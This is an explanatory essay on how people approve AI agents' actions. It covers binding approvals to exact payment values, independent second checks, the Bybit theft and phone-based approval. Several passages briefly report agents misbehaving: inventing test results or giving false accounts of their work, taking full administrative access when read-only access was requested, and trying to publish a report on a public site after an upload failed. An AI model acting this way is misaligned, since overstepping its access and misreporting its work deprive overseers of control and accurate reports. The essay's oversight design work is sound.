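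The volunteers also saw only correct summaries. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when its records were complete and 51 of 80 when some were missing. A summary based on a record that omits the violation would look harmless, and a person who trusts it might do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest testing whether people notice wrong summaries.

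When researchers let a monitor block actions by itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, compared with 52 without it. They would still send "unknown" cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

A clearer display can also make people more confident than they should be. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to find information and left a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Participants judged whether its answers were right, which is a somewhat different task from deciding whether to permit an action.

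In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The trace included the estimate, but also a lot of repetitive text.

The second study compared shorter displays. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An approver could easily make the same mistake with a payment, because opening the invoice,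 finding the account number and filling in the form is a sensible process even if the number comes from a fraudster.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant screenshots. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the old display, though this gain is also uncertain because so few people took part. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

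The researchers suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had based the annotations on the agent's own trace, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. In the four-screen experiment, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the summary than with the log. That summary used the monitor's records and gave no verdict, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

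The list of assumptions seems worth including in approval requests. Participants praised it, and some used it to find errors. For the coffee-parts owner, the line that matters would be "Assumed that the email with the new account number is genuine".

### Binding the approval to the action

If the software shows details from one source and executes details from another, a person can judge a request correctly and still approve a different action. An agent's own account is a poor source for either set of details. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues in which the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results.

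A bound approval is valid only for the exact action and values that the approver saw. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already sets a similar requirement for remote electronic payments in the European Union. A bank that uses strong authentication for such a payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code that confirms the payment must be specific to both, and changing either makes the code invalid. The bank may accept the code only once, and it must protect the displayed information from tampering throughout.

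Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, applies this precedent to AI agents. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, follows an imaginary employee's request for access to a dashboard through a similar process. Both are opinion pieces by people who work in the industry, and neither reports a controlled test. For the €6,400 payment, their advice would work roughly as follows:

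1. The agent proposes the payment to the program that can pay suppliers. The program creates a draft order with an account, a payee and an amount.
2. The approval screen takes these values from the draft. The agent may add its reasons, but it cannot edit the values on the screen.
3. The owner approves with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. The program stores her approval together with the values she saw.
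4. Just before paying, the program compares the order with the stored values. If the account or amount has changed, it discards the approval and sends her a new request.
5. Once it has paid, the program marks the approval as used. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, it gets the result of the first payment and can't trigger a second.

The approval should also expire if nobody uses it. Gervais suggests testing the process by approving a valid request and then changing its destination, widening its permissions or swapping the file. The program should reject every altered version.

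The binding has to include everything that determines the effect. If the owner approves the command `python3 setup.py` and the software binds only those words, the agent can still rewrite the file before running it. The software should store a fingerprint of the file's contents, a short value that changes when the file does. An approval to send `report.csv` needs the same protection. For a batch of payments, the EU regulation ties the code to the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this rule doesn't fix how the total is divided among the payees. A company can close that gap by binding each amount separately.

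Binding doesn't show the owner whether the account is the right one. If the agent copied a fraudster's number into the draft, the screen, her approval and the final order will all match. She can look up the account used last month, phone the supplier or use the bank's check of the payee's name. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). It should catch an account in a stranger's name, but may miss one that a fraudster opened under a name close to the supplier's.

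The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication for payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, but banks must still require it when the customer adds to or changes the list. A company that lets its agent pay known accounts without approval should likewise require approval for changes to its list of known accounts. Otherwise, the agent could add the new number to the list and then pay it.

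### Approving a plan or a step

It's unclear whether asking the owner once, at 11 p.m., to approve a plan for the whole night would work better than asking about each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another method, think the job has grown too large or remember something they forgot to mention. They also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't done the work yet. If 2 plans in 1,000 were harmful, at least 388 of the 390 rejections would be of harmless plans.

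A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. Anthropic describes an agent that its staff asked to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account. In another session, the agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated reviewer blocked both actions. A person could reasonably have approved either plan, because the danger was in how the agent carried it out.

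The same is true of the aquarium task, where nobody could have predicted that the agent would fail to find a price and make one up. In the coffee-parts shop, "pay the invoices due this week" is a good plan, but it contains no account numbers.

Plans help settle what the user wants and forbids. The software can save that wording and quote it in later requests, as the consequence screen did with the original restriction. The owner would still have to approve the new account separately.

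### Making approval slower on purpose

People can overlook a crucial detail even when the screen shows it clearly. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to prevent this with small obstacles. They recruited people online and paid them to review web games, but did not tell them the study was about security. The third game appeared to need new software from Microsoft, but in some cases the installation window listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft".

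Some participants had to retype the publisher's name or drag the mouse across it before they could install the software. Others had to wait while the name appeared letter by letter. These steps delayed only the risky choice, and anyone could close the window immediately. In this experiment and a second one about excessive permissions, the best designs cut the share of people who made the less safe choice by up to half.

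Their third experiment was the one described earlier, in which few people noticed a change in a familiar dialog box. With the best obstacles, people were two to three times as likely to notice the change immediately. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated this experiment with different amounts of exposure. With some of the obstacles, heavier exposure made people less likely to respond to the change, but this did not happen with the two that forced them to interact with the changed text. A delay alone may therefore lose its effect as people get used to it, while making them interact with the text seems to keep working, at least for the length of an online experiment.

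Retyping a detail helps people notice it but doesn't help them judge whether it is right. Anyone who reads "Miicr0s0ft" can see that it looks wrong, but a fraudster's account number looks like any other, so retyping it from the screen would take the owner's time without giving her a reason to doubt it.

Another kind of obstacle, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, makes people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such obstacles reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when its design helped them perform better. A company that chooses the approval screen its users prefer may therefore choose a worse one. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful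 thinking, so some approvers may gain little.

For the supplier payment, the two ideas could be combined. The screen could hide the last four digits of the new account until the owner enters the digits that the supplier reads out over the phone. She could copy them from the email instead, but she would know that she was skipping the call. Nobody has tested this for agents' requests. It suits the occasional payment to a new account, since nobody would tolerate it fifty times a day. Refusing or postponing the payment should take only one click.

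### Two requests for the same payment

A bad request for the 02:40 payment might read:

> Supplier invoice ready to pay: €6,400. I have checked the details and everything matches. Approve or refuse?

The agent wrote the whole request, which doesn't include the account number or mention the email. The agent's claim that "everything matches" could be true of the invoice and the draft order even if the account belongs to a fraudster. The owner could read the request carefully and still have no reason to refuse.

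A better request takes each fact from a source that the agent can't edit:

| What the owner sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| You asked: "Pay the invoices due this week." | Her instruction at 11 p.m., word for word |
| Pay €6,400 to your regular supplier, at a new account | The draft order that the payment program will execute |
| All earlier payments to this supplier went to a different account | The bank's payment history |
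| The new account number came from an email that arrived yesterday afternoon | The record of the agent's steps, with a link to the email |
| There is no record that anyone has confirmed the change with the supplier | The supplier's file, which has no entry for a call |
| The invoice is due on Friday | The invoice, with a link |
| To approve, call the supplier and enter the last four digits of its account | The phone number on file since before the email |
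| Refuse, or decide later | Buttons that work at once |

The request doesn't label the payment as fraud, because the software hasn't determined whether it is. It takes longer to read than the bad request, and the call might take five minutes. If the supplier's bookkeeper reads out the same four digits, the program shows the full account number and the owner can approve only that payment. If the bookkeeper has never heard of a new account, the owner refuses the payment and tells the supplier that somebody is sending email in its name.

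## When a second person helps

The owner of the coffee-parts business could ask her office manager to approve the €6,400 payment as well. Hospitals use a second check for some drugs, nuclear plants use one for some equipment, and many companies use one for large payments. A second approval takes another person's time and delays the payment until both people have answered. It is worth having only if the second person would refuse harmful requests that the first one lets through.

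### Four ways to involve a second person

A check is independent when the second person's errors don't follow from the first person's. Suppose the office manager receives the payment request without knowing what the owner decided, finds the supplier's phone number in an old contract and calls to ask about the new account. The manager can then discover the fraud even if the email fooled the owner. The EU's two-person rule for some biometric identifications requires this kind of separate verification.

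Other arrangements put two names in the log. With a countersignature, the office manager only confirms that the owner has approved the payment, and he may know nothing else about it. In a review, he examines the payment but already knows the owner's decision. That makes him more likely to agree with her, if the anchoring that Mitchell and colleagues describe for AI decisions also occurs with a coworker's decisions.

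When duties are split, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. A dishonest employee needs an accomplice to steal, but honest mistakes can still get through. If the person preparing the payment believes a fraudster's email, the person releasing it receives an order that looks normal but has the wrong account number. When an agent prepares payments and the owner releases them, the duties are already split, but the owner is the only person who checks the payments.

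*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in dangerous industries, collects engineering definitions of different kinds of checks from a US Department of Energy handbook. In independent verification, someone confirms the state of a component or document at a different time and place from the person who worked on it. In peer-checking, two people work side by side so that one can stop the other's error before it happens. An approval gate needs a check before the action, as in peer-checking, by someone working separately, as in independent verification. "Double-checking", the usual term in hospitals, is much vaguer. It can mean going over your own work, going over it with a colleague, or having a colleague check it independently.

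### What two approvers catch together

Suppose two approvers each miss 20% of harmful requests, and an action needs a yes from both. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, they miss 20%, the same as one person alone.

Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for estimating human error in nuclear plants puts three levels of dependence between these extremes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the handbook's five equations into one. With the degree of dependence *a* written as a fraction, it is

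*P*(second misses, given that the first missed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*,

where *k* is the second person's ordinary miss rate. Multiplying the result by the first person's miss rate gives the share of harmful requests that both miss.

| Dependence | *a* | Second misses, once the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
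| High | 1/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The values of *a* are educated guesses. Swain and Guttmann call them interim in the draft of the handbook that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published in October 1980. They had earlier used a quarter, a half and three quarters for the three middle levels of dependence, but dropped that scale because even low dependence made a double failure seem far too likely. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than 40 years, although nobody documented a basis for the numbers.

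Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the estimates don't show how dependent two approvers are. The NRC has since developed a model that also covers which factors make a later error more likely. For approvers, the old equations are mainly useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a second person shrinks as dependence increases. Swain and Guttmann thought that two people on a job were rarely completely dependent, and even more rarely completely independent.

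Adding a second inattentive approver doesn't make up for the inattention of the first. If two people each detect 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their errors are independent, together they detect 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. It would take eleven such people, with independent errors, to match one careful approver who detects 80%.

A pair also refuses more harmless requests than one person does. If either person can stop an action, and each independently refuses 5% of harmless requests, the pair refuses almost 10%.

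Adding a second approver can let more harmful requests through if either person's approval is enough, because both must then refuse a request to stop it. Two independent approvers who each detect 80% of harmful requests would stop 64%, fewer than one of them alone. A company can create this situation by accident if it lets its agent take a refused request to someone else.

### Why two people make the same mistake

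In the NRC draft, Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. They illustrate several levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat an error. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes the check less dependent, but a 3 that looks like an 8 may still cause the same error twice. After a day, the person will probably have forgotten the arithmetic but may still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

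If the same person gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm can't correct it because it has only the customer's figures. The office manager has the same problem if he sees only the invoice and the email. He can confirm that the account number in the payment matches the one in the email, but he can't tell whether the number in the email is correct.

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a guide to another method of estimating human error at nuclear plants, traces dependence to a person's mindset. A slip, such as pressing the wrong button, doesn't make a later error more likely if the operator understands the situation, but an operator who has misunderstood it will probably get later actions wrong too. A new crew or a long wait may not help, because a whole organisation can share a false belief. New information helps if it is strong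 enough to change someone's mind. In one of the guide's examples, operators might disbelieve a gauge that shows the reactor's coolant level falling, but the pump alarms that follow would force them to think again.

If the coffee-parts owner misread a digit of the account number, that would be a slip, and a second reader would probably notice it. Believing the email is genuine would be a misunderstanding, which a second person who reads the same email may well share, but a phone call to the supplier provides new information.

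Whaley and Kelly also say that when people check an operator's work over the operator's shoulder, an analyst should assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third, unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. Under this rule, three approvers who each miss 20% would together miss 0.2 × 0.314 × 0.6, or 3.8%, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. Approvers in separate offices may do better, but the calculation shows the risk of treating three signatures as three independent checks.

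Two people who never speak to each other can still miss the same requests, because some are harder than others. Suppose that half of all harmful requests are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each person misses 40% of the other half. Each then misses 20% overall, but the pair misses half of 0.4², or 8%, twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. In general, if two people find the same requests hard, they both miss

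*q̄*² + Var(*q*),

where *q* is the chance that either one misses a particular request, *q̄* is its average over all harmful requests and Var(*q*) is its variance.

Choosing approvers with different skills might remove this overlap, but putting them in separate rooms doesn't. If one approver is good at recognising fraud and the other dangerous code, the pair may even miss less than 4%.

### When each person relies on the other

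Someone who knows that a colleague is also checking may make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. The figures so far leave this out. If each person's miss rate rises from 20% to 40% in a pair, two people whose errors are independent still miss 16%, so the company pays for a second person and gains little. If the rate rises above √0.2, or about 45%, the pair does worse than one person working alone. For people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a fall in each person's detection rate from 13.6% to about 7% would cancel the benefit of the second person.

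Watson and Sides saw signs of loafing when they helped with a safety review at a British nuclear site. Two-person checks had become superficial, and some staff believed that someone else would spot any errors. People checking a superior's work might not raise concerns. The poor reputation of these checks had also spread to checks meant to be independent. Watson and Sides give no detection rates. They also found time pressure and unclear instructions, so the decline can't be attributed to loafing alone.

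Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently. Sometimes the second nurse only confirms what the first has led them to expect. Interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the checks are unnecessary also get in the way.

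Two simulations show how double-checks can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have stopped 29 errors in drug orders or preparation at the double-check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't recognise the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and each of the other items was checked by fewer than 30%.

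A second check can therefore fail because people skip part of it or because they look at the error without recognising it. An approver who has until Friday to pay an invoice can take more care than a team resuscitating a patient. But approvers also skip steps, and a reminder to be thorough won't help those who looked at the error and didn't recognise it.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors more than a single check does. Most of the studies in that review didn't define independent checking or measure whether staff did it.

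*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies and compared their rules for preparing drugs. Compared with units that double-checked every drug, those with no second check had 1.65 times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, but the plausible range was 0.52 to 5.36. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds. The partial checks are unlikely to have caused all those errors. Units with many errors may have introduced the checks in response, or units that check may notice and report more errors.

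Some evidence also favours double-checking. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight teaching hospitals in Ethiopia, found that anaesthetists who didn't always double-check their drugs had 3.51 times the risk of reporting an error. The same paper cites an American trial in which double-checked doses had fewer errors. Both results are associations, and careful people may check more and also make fewer mistakes. The survey's "double-check" may also include an anaesthetist reading a label twice without a second person.

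These studies give a company little reason to trust a rule that only requires two signatures. They provide much less evidence about truly independent checks, because few researchers have measured them.

### Three signatures on one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a cold wallet, which is kept offline for safety. Bybit required at least three people to approve any transfer from it, using software called Safe{Wallet}.

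The attackers broke into the computer of a developer who worked on that software, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. They then changed the code behind the web page where customers review their transactions. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the new code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so other customers had no reason to notice anything.

Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer to the destination they expected. According to the chief executive's account in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the software sent a different one to the hardware devices that the signers used to approve it. The attackers obtained three valid signatures, replaced the program that controlled the wallet with their own and emptied the wallet. According to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion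 Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, the malicious code was gone from the wallet company's online storage two minutes after the theft.

A fourth signer who relied on the same page would probably have approved the transfer too. Suppose that a share *c* of harmful requests comes with false evidence that every approver trusts, and that each approver independently misses a share *q* of the rest. Together, *n* approvers miss

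*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

If *c* is 5% and *q* is 20%, two approvers miss 8.8% and three miss 5.8%. Adding more approvers cannot bring the figure below 5%.

Swain and Guttmann describe the same problem with a technician who uses one piece of test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If the technician sets up the equipment wrongly, all three calibrations will be wrong unless something arouses suspicion. They put the chance of getting all three wrong at 1 in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, each with a chance of 1 in 100, the chance of all three would be 1 in a million.

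Bybit needed one signer with another way to read the transaction, such as a separate program on a separate computer that showed what the hardware device was about to sign. The devices had received the real transaction, but signers needed to see it in a form they could understand. A bound approval would not have been enough by itself, because the signatures were valid for the attackers' transaction. The screen also has to take its values from the transaction being signed.

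Agents can cause the same failure without an attacker. If two people approve a payment after reading the agent's summary, and the summary doesn't mention that the account has changed, neither of them has the fact that might have made them refuse.

### A person and an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer might seem a better partner for a person than another person would be, because it doesn't defer to the boss or assume that a colleague has already checked. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers offers a test of this, because the testers and the reviewer judged the same dangerous commands.

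| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the reviewer would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did particularly badly on the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, catching six. If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught 13.6% of these commands, or about 16, and the pair would have detected 90.5%. They would then have caught six or fewer by chance less than once in 100 times.

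Yang and Park's method turns these counts into a degree of dependence:

*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / (*w*(1 − *k*)).

*m* is the number of commands both checkers missed, *w* is the number the first checker missed, and *k* is the second checker's ordinary miss rate. If the reviewer comes first, *m* is 110, *w* is 116 and *k* is 0.864, so *a* is about 0.62. That is above the handbook's level for high dependence, but this estimate is based on only six refusals, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.8.

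If the person comes first, *w* is 910, *k* is 0.11 and *a* is only about 0.01. The reviewer blocked 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved, or 88%, which is almost its usual rate. The reviewer would therefore have helped the testers a great deal, but they would have added almost nothing to it. A company that already has a good reviewer should ask what a person would add to it, which can be very different from what the reviewer would add to a person.

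The dependence in this experiment more likely arose because some commands looked harmless to both people, as in the earlier example of easy and hard requests. It probably didn't come from one person influencing the other.

An expert who approves a high-stakes change to her own system might do much better than the testers, because she has something to lose and knows what she has agreed to. Suppose she normally detects 80% of harmful requests. If her errors were independent of the reviewer's, together they would detect 97.8%. Even if her errors were highly dependent on the reviewer's, together they would detect 93.4%, because she would stop 40% of the harmful requests that the reviewer missed.

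The second person's overall detection rate doesn't show which of these figures is closer, because she may mostly catch requests that the reviewer would have blocked anyway. The company has to measure how many she catches among the requests that the reviewer allows. It should also check whether she is less careful when she knows the reviewer has already approved a request.

### Setting up the second check

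Watson and Sides observe that organisations often add a check hastily after something goes wrong, without asking how the check itself might fail. When a check needs to be independent, they recommend separating the two people in time and distance and giving them different sources of information.

For the owner and her office manager, separate evidence matters most. He should start from the supplier's file or a phone call, and shouldn't rely on the email or her notes on it. If they both have to rely on the same bank record, they should at least open it separately.

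The software should also hide the first person's answer until the second person has given theirs. This is especially useful when the first approver is the boss. An office manager who can see that the owner has approved a payment has to contradict her to refuse it. If the software hides her decision, he only has to say what he found. They can discuss any disagreement afterwards, while the payment stays on hold.

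Each person also needs to know exactly what they are responsible for checking. "Confirm the new account with the supplier by phone" is a better instruction than "approve the payment", because a colleague can tell whether it has been done. Having the owner check the amount while the office manager checks the account saves time, but each fact gets only one check. If the office manager misses 20% of false accounts, the two of them together still miss 20%.

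Watson and Sides give an example of how the same instruction can lead to very different checks. Two pairs of operators have to confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. In one pair, each person does all the checks separately, while in the other, one person checks and the other watches. Both pairs could fill in the same form, so a company that wants independent checks should have each person record what they looked at and when.

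People with different incentives may also notice different things. A sales manager who needs the supplier's parts by Friday has a reason to approve the payment, while someone who must explain any loss has a reason to doubt it. If the company judges both by how quickly they clear invoices, they are under the same pressure. The argument for different incentives is mostly common sense, although Swain and Guttmann list similar responsibilities among the factors that increase dependence.

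Agents also make it less clear who counts as the second person. Many software teams require someone other than the author to approve a change. If an engineer asks an agent to write code and the change appears under the agent's name, the engineer might be allowed to approve it. The log would then show two names even though only one person was involved. The rule should treat whoever instructed the agent as an author of the change and require another person to approve it.

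A second approver also has to be worth the cost, and for the €6,400 payment one proper phone call is enough. If 1 in 100 changes of account is fraudulent and the owner detects 90% of the frauds by phoning the supplier, the average remaining loss on the payment is €6.40. An office manager who independently detects 90% of the rest would save €5.76, which hardly pays for ten minutes of his time. If his check were highly dependent on the owner's, he would save only €2.88.

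If the payment were €640,000, an independent second check would save €576 on average. The office manager should then make his own call and ask for someone other than the bookkeeper who spoke to the owner, because a dishonest bookkeeper would give him and the owner the same false account number.

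## Approving later and from a phone

The owner of the coffee-parts shop has only a phone between getting up and reaching her desk, and she spends part of that time on a train with an unreliable signal. She could answer her agent's requests on the way, or leave them until she has the invoices in front of her.

No published study seems to compare how well people judge an agent's actions on a phone and at a desk. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people supervised an agent on manipulative websites, accepted only participants with access to a desktop computer. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on login prompts, interruptions and mobile browsing, and applies to agents only indirectly.

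### Screen, setting and delay

When approval moves to a phone, the approver usually has a smaller screen and more distractions, and she often answers long after the agent asked. These changes can also occur separately. Someone who answers on her watch during a meeting has a tiny screen and divided attention but no delay, and someone who opens last night's requests at her desk has only the delay.

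To refuse a harmful request for the right reason, an approver needs the revealing fact on her screen, has to read it, and has to recognise it as a reason to refuse. Her detection rate is then

*d* = *s* × *a* × *j*,

where *s* is the chance that the fact is on the screen, *a* is the chance that she reads it if it is there, and *j* is the chance that she recognises its importance once she has read it. Suppose these are 90%, 80% and 90% at a desk, which gives a detection rate of 65%. If a phone notification cuts the text so short that *s* falls to 30%, she detects 22%. If she opens the full request but reads it on a crowded platform, where *a* is 40%, she detects 32%. With both problems, she detects 11%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a better display does little for someone who isn't reading it.

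Delay can lower *j*, because by morning she may have forgotten what she asked for and why a detail matters. A request that was harmless when the software wrote it can also become harmful while it waits. Unless the software updates the request, the fact that reveals the harm won't appear on a screen of any size.

Very short requests are the easiest to get wrong. A notification might have room for "Pay €6,400 to your regular supplier", which is true but omits that the money is going to a new account. *Breaking Mobile Notification-based Authentication with Concurrent Attacks Outside of Mobile Devices* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2023) reports that login prompts on watches generally show only a company's logo, and that participants in its laboratory study approved 82.2% of requests to log in to a different service from the one they were using.

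### How a request reaches the phone

People whose agents run on a remote server often deal with them through a chat app such as Discord. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) argue in *AgentClick* that long text is hard to review there and that typing corrections is cumbersome. Their tool puts the agent's work on a web page. In their walkthrough, the user gets a prompt in Discord, opens the link on a phone, reads the full draft of an email, edits a paragraph and confirms, and the agent then sends it. They didn't run a controlled user study.

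Agent Approve (2026) sells an iPhone and Apple Watch app that works with Claude Code and other coding agents. When an agent needs permission, the app shows the command and its context, and the user approves or denies it with one tap. The app can also remember a decision, so a tap made while the user is busy with something else could become a standing rule.

Companies that want a formal record can use backchannel authorization, in which two servers arrange the approval directly and don't go through the user's browser. The standard for this is known as CIBA, and Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) set it out in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*. It extends OpenID Connect, a common system for logging in to one service through another. For the supplier payment, it would work like this:

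1. The payment software contacts an identity provider, the service that knows the owner and her phone. It names her, lists the access it wants, and may add a short message and a time limit.
2. The provider checks the request and replies at once with an identifier and the number of seconds before the request lapses.
3. The provider contacts the owner's phone. She proves who she is, then permits or refuses.
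4. The payment software learns the result in one of three ways. It can keep asking, by default every five seconds (poll), wait for a notice and then fetch the result (ping), or have the provider send the result itself (push).
5. If the owner said yes, the software receives a token, a digital pass that lets it use the bank's service. The identifier from step 2 then stops working.

The standard's examples are a call centre identifying a caller, a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper paying at a till. In all three, the person is awake and expecting the prompt. Its sample request expires after 120 seconds, so a request sent at 23:00 would expire long before an owner who answers at 07:30 saw it.

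The short message is a problem too. It is optional, and it is meant to let someone check that two screens belong to the same transaction. The sample is just "W4SCT". The sleeping owner has no other screen to match with her phone, so the message has to explain the payment by itself. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message in its version of the standard for sharing identity details and defines it as a readable statement of purpose, which is closer to what an agent's approver needs.

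CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted prompts, a secret code that the user must supply for each request. The requesting software isn't allowed to store the code, so an agent working overnight could not use this defence without waking the owner. A company would need another way to limit how often its agent can ask for approval.

IBM describes using CIBA with two security companies, Auth0 and Yubico, to approve high-risk actions by agents. Its example request, "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", would look the same if a fraudster had changed the vendor's account number. A company using this method still has to send the details any approval request needs, and the bank's service has to check that the token covers only this payment.

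### Evidence from login prompts

Many people already approve login requests on a phone every day. *DuoLungo* (2026) studied 2,559 users of one such system, Duo, at the University of California, Irvine. Answering a prompt took nearly eight seconds on average, and 4.35% of authentications failed because the user did not complete the Duo step. Almost all login prompts come from the user's own login, so approving quickly is usually right. If an agent's request arrives on the same phone with the same two buttons, people may approve it quickly out of habit, though nobody appears to have tested this.

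In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 participants make 24 practice logins each. The login page and the phone prompt each showed a code, and participants were supposed to approve only if the two matched. They approved more than 95% of the genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones.

The researchers also had participants log in either on a PC, with both codes in view, or on the phone itself, where they had to switch between two apps. The researchers expected more mistakes with phone logins but found no significant difference in how many fraudulent logins people approved. Codes of four and six characters also gave similar results. Participants always approved on a phone, so the study doesn't compare phone and desktop approval. The results do suggest that people can miss a mismatch even when both codes are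 in view, and a larger screen would not be enough for those people.

Microsoft found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, a far lower error rate than among Jubur's participants (Weinert, 2022, *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*). Weinert was writing about attacks in which someone else tries to log in, so the prompt is usually unexpected. Jubur's participants saw fraudulent prompts while they were logging in and expecting one. The two studies differ in other ways, but surprise probably explains much of the gap. An agent's owner expects it to ask for things, so her position is closer to that of Jubur's participants.

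Repeated prompts make a mistaken approval more likely. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who send a user hundreds of login prompts until the user accepts one by accident or to make them stop. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 prompts would succeed against 63% of users. An agent that keeps repeating a refused request could have the same effect even if it isn't malicious, so the software should refuse repeats automatically unless something relevant has changed.

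Microsoft's remedy is number matching, which requires the user to type a two-digit number from the login screen into the phone. A user who isn't logging in doesn't have that number. Weinert reports that number matching, together with details of the app and location, "eliminated" these attacks in tests with customers, but gives no figures. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft later made number matching standard. Gervais notes that the US standards institute NIST has also stopped accepting prompts that only ask people to compare codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing.

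Number matching cannot be used unchanged to approve an agent's actions. It works for logins because the number appears on the login screen, which the victim of an attacker's login attempt can't see. If an agent's software showed the owner a number to copy, it would show a valid number for a fraudulent payment too. The owner needs a value from a source the agent can't influence, such as the account digits that the supplier reads out over the phone.

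### Attention on the move

For *Interaction in 4-Second Bursts* (2005), Oulasvirta, Tamminen and colleagues sent 28 people around Helsinki with a web-browsing phone and small cameras that recorded where they looked. The participants searched for information in nine situations, including a quiet laboratory, a café, a metro car and a busy street. The researchers measured attention while pages loaded, which took about 16 seconds on average.

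People who looked away from a loading page did so after about 14 seconds in the laboratory and after less than six on a busy street, where they looked up about eight times per page. On the street, they spent 51% of the loading time looking at their surroundings, compared with 14% in the metro car and 5% in the laboratory.

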